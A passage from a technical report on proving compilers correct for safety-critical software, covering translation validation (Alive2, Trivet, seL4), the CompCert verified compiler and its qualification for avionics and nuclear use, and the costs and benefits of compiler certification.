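- **Scope.** Alive2 checks optimisations within one function, and only in the intermediate language. Errors in the later translation to machine code, where Lebar's AI agents reported so many bugs, are outside its reach.

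The trusted computing base includes Z3, the LLVM code that reads the intermediate language and Alive2's own 23,000 or so lines of C++.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, which reduces some of these limits by combining a language model with a proof checker. Trivet produces proofs in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step. It divides the problem into cases, proves the routine ones automatically and gives the rest to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which looks for a counterexample at the same time. Lean checks the final proof in either case, so a mistake by the model can waste time but cannot make a wrong translation pass.

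Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 correct and 74 incorrect LLVM optimisations. It proved all the correct ones and refuted 73 of the incorrect ones. One of the correct optimisations, for unsigned integers, replaces the test (x / y) × y ≤ x with "true". Alive2 had neither proved nor refuted the 32-bit version after two hours, but Trivet proved it in under six minutes. Trivet can also prove an optimisation for integers of every width at once, and for some loops it proves correctness for any number of iterations.

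Of 30 correct optimisations with fixed widths and no loops, Alive2 proved 20 and Trivet proved all 30. The researchers had deliberately made half of the 30 difficult for Alive2, so the result does not mean that it fails on a third of ordinary code. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per optimisation, while Trivet took about eight minutes on average. A sensible system would run Alive2 first and use Trivet for the optimisations Alive2 cannot prove.

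Trivet is still far from able to check a flight controller. It handles only integer instructions, with no memory access or floating point, and it accepts only simple loops that the optimiser replaces with loop-free code.

### From source code to binary in seL4

The most complete application of translation validation to a real system is to seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers had already proved that the C source code meets its specification, but that proof did not cover the compiled kernel. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) extended the result to the binary.

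They started from the finished executable and used a mathematical model of the ARM processor to translate its instructions into logic. They translated the C functions into the same form, then used automatic solvers to show, function by function, that the binary refines the source. The check covers linking as well as compilation. It also meets the requirement in Leroy's formula, since any property covered by the source proof now holds for the object code too, with no need to trust the compiler.

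The team used an unmodified GCC 4.5.1. At `-O1`, the check succeeded for every function that the source proof covered, about 9,500 lines of C. At `-O2`, it could handle most of the kernel. The proof does not cover the kernel's assembly routines or its volatile accesses to hardware. Alive2's 2021 version also did not cover volatile variables, which compilers often handle badly. Engineers therefore still need tests and manual review for the code that reads sensors and drives motors.

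The seL4 result would be hard to repeat for a typical product, because the seL4 team wrote the kernel with proof in mind and already had a precise mathematical meaning for its source code. A company with 200,000 lines of C and heavy use of floating point has neither advantage, but it may not need to prove everything. If a validator covered 80% of the functions in a brake controller, the team could concentrate its manual review and extra tests on the remaining 20%.

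### Repeating the work for each release

The cost of these checks depends heavily on how often the product or the compiler changes.

| Evidence | After a change to the source | After a change to the compiler or its options |
|---|---|---|
| Study of samples | Confirm that the samples still represent the program | Repeat the study |
| Analysis of the whole build | Rerun the tool and review new failures | Rerun the tool and review new failures |
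| Tests on the target | Rerun the affected tests, or all of them | Rerun all tests |
| Comparison of two builds | Rerun and investigate differences | Rerun and investigate differences |
| Translation validation | Rerun, and find other evidence for unproved functions | Rerun, and find other evidence for unproved functions |
| Qualification kit | Check that the use case still applies | Obtain or produce evidence for the new configuration |
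| Proof of the compiler | None, if the proof covers the features in use | Obtain a proof for the new version |

Rapita Systems compares two of these approaches for Level A. Studying the compiler takes a lot of effort at the start, but later projects can reuse the result if they keep the same compiler, options and coding rules. Examining one build takes less effort, but the team has to repeat it after any change. For example, if a study takes 600 hours and manually examining one build takes 60, the two approaches have taken equal time by the tenth build, which a project with frequent releases may reach within a few months. A company can also spread the work by studying only the riskiest constructs for its first product and adding more with each later one.

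Reuse can, however, discourage compiler updates. Morton notes that companies often cite the cost of a new study as a reason not to update, even when problems call for it. A team can then end up keeping known bugs to preserve its evidence. Automatic checks weaken this incentive because rerunning them takes mostly computer time. Engineers still have to deal with whatever the tool cannot prove, but they can concentrate on results that differ from the previous release.

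A checking tool is also easier to qualify than a compiler, because it can miss an error but cannot put one into the airborne software. At Level A it needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, while a compiler needs TQL-1. Even a research tool could in principle qualify at TQL-5, if the team can define what it needs from the tool and test that the tool provides it.

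## Compilers with a proof of correctness

A team that checks object code has to repeat the work for every release. The developers of a verified compiler instead prove, once for each compiler version, that any program it compiles keeps its meaning. Xavier Leroy's group at the French research institute Inria created CompCert, the first such compiler on the market, and the German company AbsInt has sold it since 2015.

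### The theorem

In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) define the meaning of a program as the set of its possible behaviours. A behaviour covers whether the program stops normally, stops with a run-time error such as a division by zero, or runs forever, as control software usually should. It also has a trace, the sequence of the program's inputs and outputs, including every access to a volatile variable. Ordinary calculations and memory accesses are not part of the trace, so the compiler may change them.

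Let B(P) be the set of behaviours of a program P. Leroy (2018), in *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools*, prints the theorem in the form that the proof checker reads. In ordinary notation it is:

If compile(S) = OK(C), then for every b ∈ B(C) there is some b′ ∈ B(S) such that b = b′ or b improves b′

Every behavior b of the compiled program C either matches or improves on some behavior b′ that the source program S allows. Here, b improves on b′ only when b′ ends in a run-time error and b performs the same inputs and outputs up to that point, after which b may do anything.

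Leroy and colleagues illustrate the second case with this program:

```c
int main(void) { int t[2]; t[2] = 1; return 0; }
```

The array has only entries 0 and 1, so the assignment writes past its end, and the source program's only behaviour is a run-time error. The object code might write into unused memory and finish normally, or it might overwrite `main`'s return address and continue from an arbitrary place. CompCert may also delete the assignment because nothing reads `t[2]`. The theorem permits all three outcomes.

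The guarantee therefore applies only when the compiler accepts the program and the source contains no undefined behaviour. The second case then never arises, and the theorem reduces to B(C) ⊆ B(S), which is the same requirement as T(x) ⊆ P(x). A proof about the source code therefore carries over to the object code. B(C) can be smaller than B(S) because CompCert fixes choices that C leaves open, such as which of two function calls runs first.

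### Proving one pass

CompCert uses 20 passes and 11 intermediate languages to compile C source files to object code. Each language that the proof covers, from C to assembly, has a formal semantics, which is a set of rules for how one step of execution changes the program's state. In assembly language, the state is the contents of the registers and memory, and a step executes one instruction. In C, the state also includes the statement to execute next and each variable's location in memory.

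To prove a pass correct, the developers define when a state s of the program before the pass matches a state c of the program after it, written s ~ c. They then prove three things:

1. The two programs start in matching states.
2. If s ~ c and the first program can step from s to s′, then the second can go from c to some c′ with the same inputs and outputs, and s′ ~ c′.
3. If s ~ c and the first program has finished, the second finishes with the same result.

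In this simulation argument, applying the second point repeatedly shows that the two programs perform the same inputs and outputs for as long as they run.

Constant propagation, one of CompCert's optimisations, replaces calculations that the compiler can do in advance. Suppose a program contains these lines, where `p` is an input:

```
1: n = 4
2: m = n * 3
3: r = m + p
```

The pass first works out which facts must be true on reaching each line. At line 2, `n` is 4. At line 3, `n` is 4 and `m` is 12. The pass then changes line 2 to `m = 12`. For this pass, two states match if both programs are at the same line, all variables and memory have the same contents, and the recorded facts for that line are true. In this slightly simplified version of the argument, the simulation step for line 2 goes as follows:

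1. Both programs are at line 2 in matching states, so `n` is 4 in both.
2. The original program multiplies `n` by 3 and stores 12 in `m`.
3. The optimised program stores 12 in `m` without multiplying.
4. Both programs are now at line 3 with the same contents, and the recorded facts for line 3 are true. The states match again.

The proof has to cover every program, so it cannot rely on particular values such as 4 and 3. The developers prove that the analysis never records a false fact. They also prove that, for each operation the pass can calculate in advance, the compiler gets the same result as the program would for all possible values. LLVM bug 3115 would have blocked this proof, because the developers would have had to prove that `X && 1` is true even when X is 0.

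Other passes need small adjustments to the argument. If a pass deletes an instruction, the original program takes a step while the optimised one takes none. The proof must show that this cannot go on forever, or a program that should keep running could compile to one that stops. The simulation shows that the compiled program can do whatever the source does, but the theorem needs the converse, that the compiled program does nothing else. The converse follows because assembly code has only one possible next step for given inputs. The compilation step that picks an evaluation order for C expressions needs a separate argument, since C allows several.

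### Joining the passes and checking the proof

Simulations combine easily. Suppose one pass turns program P₁ into P₂ and the next turns P₂ into P₃. A state of P₁ then matches a state of P₃ if some state of P₂ matches both, and the three properties follow from those of the two separate passes. Leroy and colleagues proved 15 simulations and joined them into one theorem. A developer who improves one pass has to redo its proof, but usually not the proofs of the others.

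The proofs have far too many cases to check by hand, so CompCert's developers wrote them in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Its users build a proof with the help of automatic procedures, and a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. A fault in these procedures cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. The developers also wrote most of the compiler in Coq's language, and Coq translates it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, to produce a program that runs.

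Leroy reports that the whole development is 100,000 lines of Coq and took six person-years. The compiler itself makes up 15% of the lines and the proof scripts 54%, so there are more than three lines of proof for each line of compiler.

For some algorithms, checking each result is easier than proving the algorithm correct. CompCert's register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, is unproved OCaml code. A proved checker examines each allocation and stops the compilation if the allocation is wrong. This use of translation validation inside the compiler keeps the allocator out of the trusted computing base.

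### What the proof leaves out

According to the CompCert release notes, the developers extended the proof to cover volatile accesses and floating-point arithmetic in 2012, the parser in 2014, the type checker in 2015 and bitfields in 2021. Volatile variables and bitfields are among the features that other compilers handle badly.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through everything that remains unproved and traced the errors that people had found there. The main gaps are:

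- preprocessing, and a step called elaboration, which works out the type and meaning of each name in the C source
- the formal models of C and of the processor
- the expansion of compound operations, such as copying a block of memory, into real instructions
- the printing of those instructions as assembly text
- the assembler, the linker and the run-time libraries
- Coq's kernel, its translation to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler

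Some of the errors were in the official compiler, and others were in CompCert-KVX, a version that Monniaux, Boulmé and others extended for the KVX processor.

| Unproved part | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | `sizeof(t)` referred to the wrong one of two arrays named `t` | An array with 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Memory copies | A faulty test for whether two registers were the same, on four processor families | Wrong object code without warning |
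| Printing | Some multiply-and-add instructions had their operands in the wrong order | Wrong object code, if the source asked for that instruction by name |
| Printing (KVX) | "not-and" came out as "and" | Wrong object code for `~(a & b)` |
| Processor model | The lists of registers that some operations overwrite were incomplete | None at the time |

The first four errors could cause miscompilations, so a verified compiler can miscompile code despite its proof. The last error shows how a wrong model can make a valid proof misleading. Some compound operations overwrite the register that holds a function's return address, but the model did not list that register as overwritten. To save time, some compilers leave the return address in its register during functions that call no others. If CompCert's developers had added that optimisation for the processors concerned, Coq would have accepted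 the proof, and the object code would have returned to the wrong place.

The proof also makes assumptions about the program's environment. CompCert models memory as unlimited, so in the model a request for more memory always succeeds. A proved optimisation could in theory delete the programmer's check for failure, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does, and safety-critical programs seldom request memory while running. The theorem also doesn't cover calls between functions compiled by CompCert and functions compiled by another compiler. If a 32-bit number is stored in a 64-bit register, for instance, the two compilers have to agree on what the other half contains.

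Much academic work aims to remove Coq's kernel and the translation to OCaml from the parts of a verified compiler that must be trusted. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé found no CompCert error that came from Coq or from the translation. They consider it very unlikely that anybody would hit such a bug by accident and not notice. CompCert's errors were ordinary programming mistakes in code that nobody had tested systematically. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend testing each case of the printing and expansion steps, moving the choices between cases into proved code, and checking the processor model against real processors.

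None of the errors was in a proved part, which agrees with the Csmith results. Monniaux and Boulmé also estimate that CompCert releases have many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers, but usual compilers have more users to find bugs.

Users can check some of the gaps themselves. CompCert includes an interpreter that runs a program step by step and reports undefined behaviour, and that is proved to follow the same model of C. AbsInt's Valex tool compares the finished executable with CompCert's internal version of the assembly code, including instructions, variables and addresses, and so catches errors introduced by the assembler and linker. In 2018 Valex supported only PowerPC processors.

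### Airbus and the price of unoptimised code

Airbus was interested in CompCert mainly because it wanted faster compiled code. Engineers draw the flight control laws as diagrams made from standard symbols, such as an addition or a filter, and a qualified generator turns the diagrams into C. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues explain in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* that Airbus then compiles the C with all optimisation off, so the ordinary compiler translates each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers test each pattern thoroughly and confirm that the program contains no others, which is much cheaper than verifying a million lines after every change.

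Compiling without optimisation produces slow code. To add two numbers, the program loads both from memory, adds them and stores the result, even if the next symbol needs that result immediately. CompCert often keeps all three numbers in registers, which reduces the four instructions to one.

Bedin França and colleagues measured this in 2011 on about 2,500 files that resembled real flight control software. They compared worst-case execution times, which are upper limits on how long a piece of code can take, calculated by an analysis tool from the executable. These limits matter because a late command to a control surface can be as bad as a wrong one. The table shows the change from Airbus's practice of compiling without optimisation.

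| Compiler | Worst-case time | Code size | Reads from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% |
| Ordinary compiler, fully optimised | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% |
| Ordinary compiler, optimised except for registers | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% |

CompCert saved about two thirds as much time as full optimisation would have. The last row shows that almost all of the gain on this kind of program came from better use of registers.

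A year later, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, using about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight control program. The average worst-case time for each task fell by 10.6% and the code size by 13.8%. The time saving was only 3.8% for the slowest tenth of the files, because many of them spend their time waiting for hardware, and no compiler can shorten that wait.

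Optimisation also broke Airbus's method of calculating these times. The analysis tool sometimes needs a hint, for instance that a number used to look up a table lies between 0 and 9. Airbus used to attach the hint at a fixed place in a fixed code pattern, but in optimised code the place varies. CompCert's developers therefore let engineers write the hint in the C source, and the proof treats it as an output. The hint produces no instructions, only a comment in the assembly code that gives the register holding the number. Because the theorem covers outputs, it guarantees that the comment is in the right place and refers to the right value.

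### Two nuclear systems

MTU, a German maker of diesel engines, went further and used CompCert in a product. Its engines drive emergency generators that supply power to nuclear plants when the grid fails, and the engine controller's software has to comply with IEC 60880. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, describe MTU's problems with its previous compiler, an established commercial product. New bugs appeared from time to time, and the team had to assess each one and sometimes change the code and the review checklists. When the supplier ended normal support, MTU could either pay to have newer bugs checked against its old version or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite, but it found neither option satisfactory.

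CompCert required only one change to the source code. The previous compiler had run without optimisation, so the new code was faster. The worst-case response time of a control cycle fell by 28%, and its stack use fell by about 40%. All functional tests passed. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that this is modest evidence about the compiler, because MTU uses a small, conservative subset of C without bitfields or unions.

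MTU's qualification used a different method for each stage. GCC does the preprocessing, and a test suite covers the few preprocessor features that MTU's coding rules allow. The proof covers compilation, supplemented by a conformance suite for the unproved steps. Valex checks the output of the assembler and linker. The theorem also requires that the source contain no undefined behaviour, which a static analyser called Astrée checks. Astrée may report errors that cannot happen, but it is designed never to miss a real one. MTU qualified Astrée and Valex as well.

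Framatome, a French company that builds reactors, uses CompCert in TELEPERM XS, a family of systems that can shut a reactor down. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how it checks both translations, from diagrams to C and from C to object code. Engineers connect ready-made function blocks on a screen, and a generator writes the C. A separate program then reads the diagrams and the C and confirms that:

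- both contain exactly the same blocks
- both contain the same connections between them
- the C code calls each block before any block that needs its result

The last check accepts any valid order, so if an addition and a comparison both feed a multiplication, the generator may call either first. The checking program shares no code with the generator, and Framatome wrote it in a different programming language to make it unlikely that both contain the same fault.

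CompCert then compiles the generated C for ARM processors, but it handled long runs of small copies badly. These copies move signals into and out of the calculations, sometimes thousands in a row, and the system typically repeats all of them every 50 milliseconds. Kreckel and Bérard report in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* that CompCert's code for these copies was about twice as large and slow as GCC's. CompCert's optimisations cannot change a memory copy, and the step that expands the copy into instructions is unproved and had produced wrong code on four processor families.

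Berard and Kreckel proved a better method of copying memory in Chamois, an extended version of CompCert from the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble. If one copy moves four bytes and the next moves the following five, the compiler merges them into a single nine-byte copy. An unproved routine proposes which copies to merge, and a proved checker accepts or rejects the proposal. The compiler then works out how the block lies in memory and splits it into pieces that single instructions can move, here two of four bytes and one of one byte. The splitting is fully proved, so only a simple one-to-one translation of each piece remains unproved.

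On 82 processors of a real reactor protection system, the copying code ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the variables so that more copies were adjacent raised this to 1.90, about the same as GCC. These figures apply only to the copying code. Framatome had not yet introduced the change into its product when Berard and Kreckel published the results in September 2026. The same change made the code faster and the trusted part smaller, which shows that safety and speed do not always conflict. Berard and Kreckel still expect full testing of each system. They see the benefit in later changes to a single diagram, for instance during a plant outage.

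### From doubt to qualification in aviation

Aviation took longer. *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?* (Leroy, 2014) describes how aircraft makers reacted to CompCert. When told that a proof gives stronger guarantees than testing, the companies replied that their software had no known flaws and that they had "perfected testing to an art". They were more receptive to practical benefits: evidence of a different kind from testing, less unit testing, quicker re-testing after a change, and faster code.

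Leroy's example of unit testing is a C function that returns the larger of two numbers. It has one line of logic and 15 tests, some of which use infinities or the special value "not a number" as inputs. A team could instead prove the function correct for all inputs, and Airbus already used such proofs for some units. But a proof about the source code can replace a test of the object code only if the compiler is trustworthy.

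The companies' other question was whether CompCert had a certification plan. Leroy concluded that "a formal verification is not a certification" and called the qualification of a C compiler something that nobody had tried and that "might not be economically viable". Several difficulties stood in the way:

- DO-178C asks a team to show that the object code contains nothing beyond what the requirements call for. The theorem covers the program's behaviour, so a compiler could add code that never runs without violating it.
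- Mathematicians define something and immediately prove facts about it. The standards prefer one team to develop and another to verify.
- The translation from Coq to OCaml was "highly suspect" to the industry, and the code it produced would probably need a manual review. The OCaml compiler raised doubts too, although a simplified version had already passed a Level A qualification inside another tool.
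- Elaboration had no written specification more abstract than the code itself, which left reviewers nothing to compare it with.

Bedin França and colleagues had been similarly cautious in 2011. They expected that winning the authorities' trust would take "intensive efforts", and they discussed an alternative in which Airbus would use the proofs to support separate checks without qualifying the compiler.

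AbsInt later joined a project to build qualification kits for CompCert and related tools, with a demonstrator at Level C, as emmtrix's *QSMA Project* describes. In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and 72, which are regional turboprop airliners. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, which carries AbsInt's announcement, describes this as the first time anyone could claim credit from using a compiler for critical avionics software. The qualification falls under DO-178C, its tool document DO-330 and its formal methods supplement DO-333.

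The credit applies to the step from source code to object code. A team can use CompCert as evidence that the object code keeps the properties of the source, even with optimisation on. If the team has formally verified the source against its low-level requirements, that result can replace some tests of the object code, including some with abnormal inputs. In Leroy's example, a proof of the maximum function could replace some or all of the 15 tests. A team that verifies its source code only by reviews and tests gains less, because it has less to carry over to the object code.

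The CompCert project calls the qualification "a huge effort" by AbsInt with guidance from Airbus. Neither announcement gives the hours, the cost or the tool qualification level, though under DO-178C's criteria this kind of certification credit suggests TQL-1 for Level A software. The qualification answers Leroy's question of whether a C compiler can be qualified, but does not show whether doing so is worth the cost. AbsInt now sells a kit that should let later customers reuse much of the work, and their costs will be better evidence of whether it is.

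### Objections and replies

CompCert compiles only C. It accepts nearly the whole language, including everything that MISRA C:2004 allows, so the missing features rarely trouble safety projects. The restriction to C matters more, because a company with a million lines of Ada or C++ cannot use CompCert for that code. Verified compilers exist for a few other languages. One is Vélus, which translates Lustre, a language for control systems, directly into one of CompCert's intermediate languages. Berard and Kreckel note that Vélus still lacks the surrounding tools that the nuclear industry needs. CompCert also has no model of concurrency, so its theorem does not cover programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, or errors like the atomic store that LLVM split in two.

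Another objection is speed. On PowerPC and ARM processors, Leroy and colleagues found CompCert's code at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised (`-O0`) code, but about 10% slower than GCC's at `-O1`, 15% slower at `-O2` and 20% slower at `-O3`. They used an old version of GCC, and both compilers have changed since. CompCert lacked loop optimisations, so it did worse on heavy numerical work. The comparison with `-O0` is the relevant one for the many safety projects that turn optimisation off. AbsInt describes a team at the Technical University of Munich that moved 125,000 lines of code for a flight control computer to CompCert when unoptimised GCC code could no longer meet its deadlines safely. A car maker that already ships code at `-O2` would have to accept slower code or buy a faster processor.

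The gap is also narrowing. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination*, added proved optimisations that avoid repeating calculations and that move unchanging ones out of loops. LLVM's bug 30935 was a mistake in the second kind of optimisation.

CompCert's licence is a practical obstacle. Anybody can download the source code, but only parts of it are open source, and companies buy commercial licences from AbsInt, whereas GCC is free. AbsInt argues that customers save the cost of finding, assessing and working around compiler bugs, and MTU's experience with its old compiler partly supports this. But the buyer still needs evidence for the unproved steps.

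The most fundamental objection is that the model of C may be wrong, or may differ from the one that another tool uses. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the seL4 kernel, gave this as the reason for checking GCC's output instead of using CompCert. The kernel's proofs use a different proof system from CompCert's, and the team could not be sure that both made the same assumptions about C. Monniaux and Boulmé consider the problem real, and their review found several small differences between CompCert's C and the standard. The usual reply is that a formal model can at least be tested. Researchers have run random programs through CompCert, its interpreter and GCC and compared the results. An ordinary compiler also depends on its developers' reading of the C standard, but that reading is spread through the code, where nobody can test it separately.

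### AI and the cost of proofs

Few compilers will ever have a proof of correctness if each proof takes six person-years. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the effort required is falling quickly. The most direct example is the Axon compiler, which an AI agent wrote along with its proofs in 34 days, though Axon is much less established than CompCert. Some of the progress doesn't involve language models. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) presents a tool that can prove a compiler correct for a previously unseen language without hints from the user. The tool uses e-graphs, a data structure for exploring many equivalent ways to write an expression. Chlipala believes it is the first general tool of this kind.

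Cheaper proofs may also reduce the need for verified compilers by letting people prove facts about the object code directly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the proofs' total length, which is 1,800 times that of CompCert's whole development. These proofs hold whichever compiler produced the code. But security properties are only part of correctness, so the proofs would miss a miscompiled remainder operation that violated none of those properties.

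*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers everything one Linux program does when it runs, including the standard C library inside it. Zellic and V12 combined AI models with expert guidance, and they chose to work on the binary partly to avoid trusting a compiler. As with all checks on object code, a manufacturer would need at least a partly new proof for each release. This drawback matters much less if AI can repair such proofs within hours.

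Neither kind of proof removes the need for a correct model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. CompCert's history supports this, because its known errors were in the models and the unproved code. It also suggests that the cost of the proof was not the main barrier in aviation, since CompCert was first publicly released in 2008 with a proof of its central passes, and the qualification for the ATR came 18 years later.

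## What certification costs and what it could prevent

AbsInt has not published what it cost to qualify CompCert for the ATR aircraft. Few figures are public for ordinary compiler certification either, and most of those come from companies that sell certified compilers.

### Licences, staff and upgrades

The most detailed estimate is in IAR's *Why validating your own toolchain for functional safety is costly and time-consuming*. IAR sells compilers with a TÜV SÜD certificate, so a high figure helps its sales. It estimates that a company validating its own compiler needs two to four engineers for 6 to 12 months, at a cost of $306,734 to $613,468. But both figures assume a full year's work at an average salary of $153,367, so two engineers who finished in six months would cost only about $153,000. The estimate covers only salaries, and overheads, outside assessors, audits and any delay to the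 product would add to it.

Independent writers agree that qualification is expensive, but none appears to have published a figure for the staff cost. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes toolchain qualification as one of the most significant and least discussed costs of certification. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013), an article by engineers from Airbus, Dassault Aviation and others, explains that aerospace teams rarely qualify the compiler, because of the effort involved. *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems* (Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, 2007), a study for the FAA, collected the views of avionics companies and tool vendors and concluded that qualifying a development tool was technically difficult and "hardly acceptable from the business perspective".

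A rough calculation shows why aviation companies were so reluctant. The rules at the time required a development tool to meet the same objectives as the airborne software it produced. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the verification tool of that name, estimates that Level A software costs about $100 per source line, because engineers complete only 3 to 12 lines a day. At that rate, a million-line compiler would cost about $100 million. DO-330 has since replaced those rules, but its top level, TQL-1, is still demanding.

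The kind of validation IAR describes costs far less, and its share of the budget depends on the size of the project. The same survey gives $25 million or more for a complex Level A system, and IAR's range is 1% to 2.5% of $25 million. For a small medical device with a software budget of $2 million, the share would be 15% to 31%.

Sharing the work with other customers is cheaper still. *Ferrocene 26.08.0 now available* (Ana, 2026) lists the qualified Rust compiler at €25 a month or €240 a year per user, with basic support, so twenty developers would pay €4,800 a year on the annual plan. Ferrous Systems can charge this little partly because it qualifies an existing compiler instead of writing its own. The price excludes the customer's own checks of its use case.

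Over a product's lifetime, compiler upgrades can cost more than the first validation. The Rust Project, which develops the standard Rust compiler, puts the lifetimes of safety-critical products at 10 to 20 years, while Ferrous Systems aims to support each stable release for two years. Suppose a company spends $300,000 on its first validation and $100,000 on each repeat, and changes compiler version every two years. Over 15 years it would upgrade seven times, spending $700,000 on repeat validations and $1 million in total.

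### Old bugs, slow code and late languages

Many projects avoid the cost of compiler upgrades by never upgrading. In a comment on the post *The Hidden Cost of Compiler Bugs*, Regehr points out that these teams never get fixes for their compiler's bugs, although they can learn to live with bugs that don't change. Regehr was describing embedded work in general, so certification is only one reason teams don't upgrade.

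Texas Instruments' *Compiler incorrectly optimizes control flow code* (2024) describes a bug in version 3.2.0 of a compiler with long-term support, which could mishandle code near an empty infinite loop. Embedded programs often use such loops on purpose, for instance to halt after a fault. A user reported the bug in September 2024, and the company marked it as fixed the following February, listing fixes for both the 3.2 series and the newer 4.0 series. A team that froze its compiler at 3.2.0 to preserve its evidence would keep the bug. Moving to the latest 3.2 version would probably be less risky than moving to 4.0, since it should contain less new code, but the team would still need to renew its evidence.

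Florian warns that a vendor that modifies a mainstream compiler before qualifying it may also be unable to update when the main project takes a different direction. Its customers then have no newer version to move to.

Another hidden cost is slow code. One contributor to *Not intended for use in medical devices*, a 1997 newsgroup discussion, wrote that safety-critical projects commonly required optimisation to be switched off. *Compiler optimization and functional safety* (Tapp, 2021) gives a reason that still applies: an optimiser can delete defensive code when it builds the complete program, even if that code was present during unit testing. But switching optimisation off makes the program slower, as Airbus found with its flight control software, and may force the manufacturer to buy a faster processor for every unit.

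Teams also forget to switch optimisation back on. In another comment below Regehr's post, a former Microsoft engineer describes unifying the build system for several of the company's products. Many modules still had reduced optimisation because of compiler bugs that Microsoft had fixed long before, and some were still targeting the 486 processor in 2003. Correcting the settings made the product faster. Regehr replied that leaving such settings alone might be rational, because a fixed bug can return.

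New languages also reach safety-critical software late. Rust has been stable since 2015, but James's post *Ferrocene*, which launched the qualification project, explained that safety-critical work typically required a "certified" compiler. Ferrous Systems numbered its first qualified release 23.06, for 2023. Railways are still waiting. Jessie's *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Railway Signaling* (2026) quotes the technical director of Universal Signalling, who says that without adequate certification Rust "cannot be deployed in real-world applications". The railway standard does not require a qualified compiler, so this is overstated, and the quotation comes from a press release for a certification project. The Rust Project reports that teams at SIL 2 and ASIL B already ship Rust, so the delay seems to fall mainly on the highest integrity levels, where Rust's protection against memory errors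 would be worth most.

### What certification can save

According to Moy and colleagues, avionics projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. In that extreme case, a $25 million project spends about $22 million on verification. If a qualified compiler cost the project $2 million, it would pay for itself by removing 9% of the verification work.

Qualified evidence about a compiler, such as CompCert's qualification for the ATR, could replace much of the work of analysing object code, which passing a conformance suite cannot do. The benefit is greatest for companies that already prove facts about their source code. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with such proofs on the A380, A350 and A400M, and Moy and colleagues report that this reduced the total effort, mostly by making maintenance easier. But the engineers also had to analyse the object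 code to confirm that the compiler preserved what they had proved.

Faster code and a more reliable compiler would save money and time even if they prevented no accidents. If faster code allowed a car maker to use a processor that cost one dollar less, the company would save $1 million on a million cars. A more reliable compiler would save the time that engineers lose to its bugs. One commenter on Regehr's post recalls a compiler bug that prevented partial rebuilds of a large program for two years, so developers had to wait for the full six-hour build.

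### The search for an accident

No public account appears to trace a fatal accident to a miscompilation. In 1995 Christopher Glaeser, whose company Nullstone sold a compiler test suite, asked a newsgroup for examples of injury, death or serious financial loss caused by compiler defects. Metzger (1995), in *compiler defects and mission critical failures*, found none in Peter Neumann's book *Computer Related Risks* and remembered none from Neumann's regular column on the subject. David Chase, a compiler engineer, knew of none either, though nearly every compiler Chase had used contained bugs.

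Lacey (2002), a member of Microsoft's Visual C++ team, raised the question again in *Catastrophic compiler errors*, asking for a compiler disaster comparable to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. One contributor was certain that anything so visible would have appeared in the online forum that collects computer-related accidents. Nick Maclaren of Cambridge University said he would be "extremely surprised" if no compiler bug had ever contributed to a disaster, but pointed out that disasters usually need several failures at once and that a good safety-critical design has interlocking checks.

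NASA made a more systematic search. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, which two NASA teams had collected over two years from mission archives, aviation reports, books and other sources. Prokop attributed none to a compiler, programming language, development tool or operating system. In 40% of the incidents, the software lacked code for a situation that nobody had planned for, and no compiler could have supplied that code. For example, F-22 fighters had trouble in 2007 when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment.

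If the 55 incidents were a random sample, finding none caused by a compiler would still be compatible with compilers causing up to about 5% of such incidents. For aircraft, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 31%, because the sample includes only eight aircraft incidents. Prokop classified how the software misbehaved and left the root causes to later research, so the study might not have revealed a miscompilation that investigators had missed.

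In 2013, Moy and colleagues wrote that nobody had attributed a death involving an airliner to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. Like Rushby's similar finding, this is evidence about the whole process, not just compilers.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in embedded software safety, keeps a list titled *potentially deadly automotive software*, taken mostly from American recall notices. It runs to November 2025, and none of its entries mentions a compiler. Many of the causes are unrelated to compilation. Ford recalled trucks in 2023 because a non-production version of the software had reached customers, and some Jeeps left the factory with the wrong version of the airbag software. But other entries give only "software error" as the cause.

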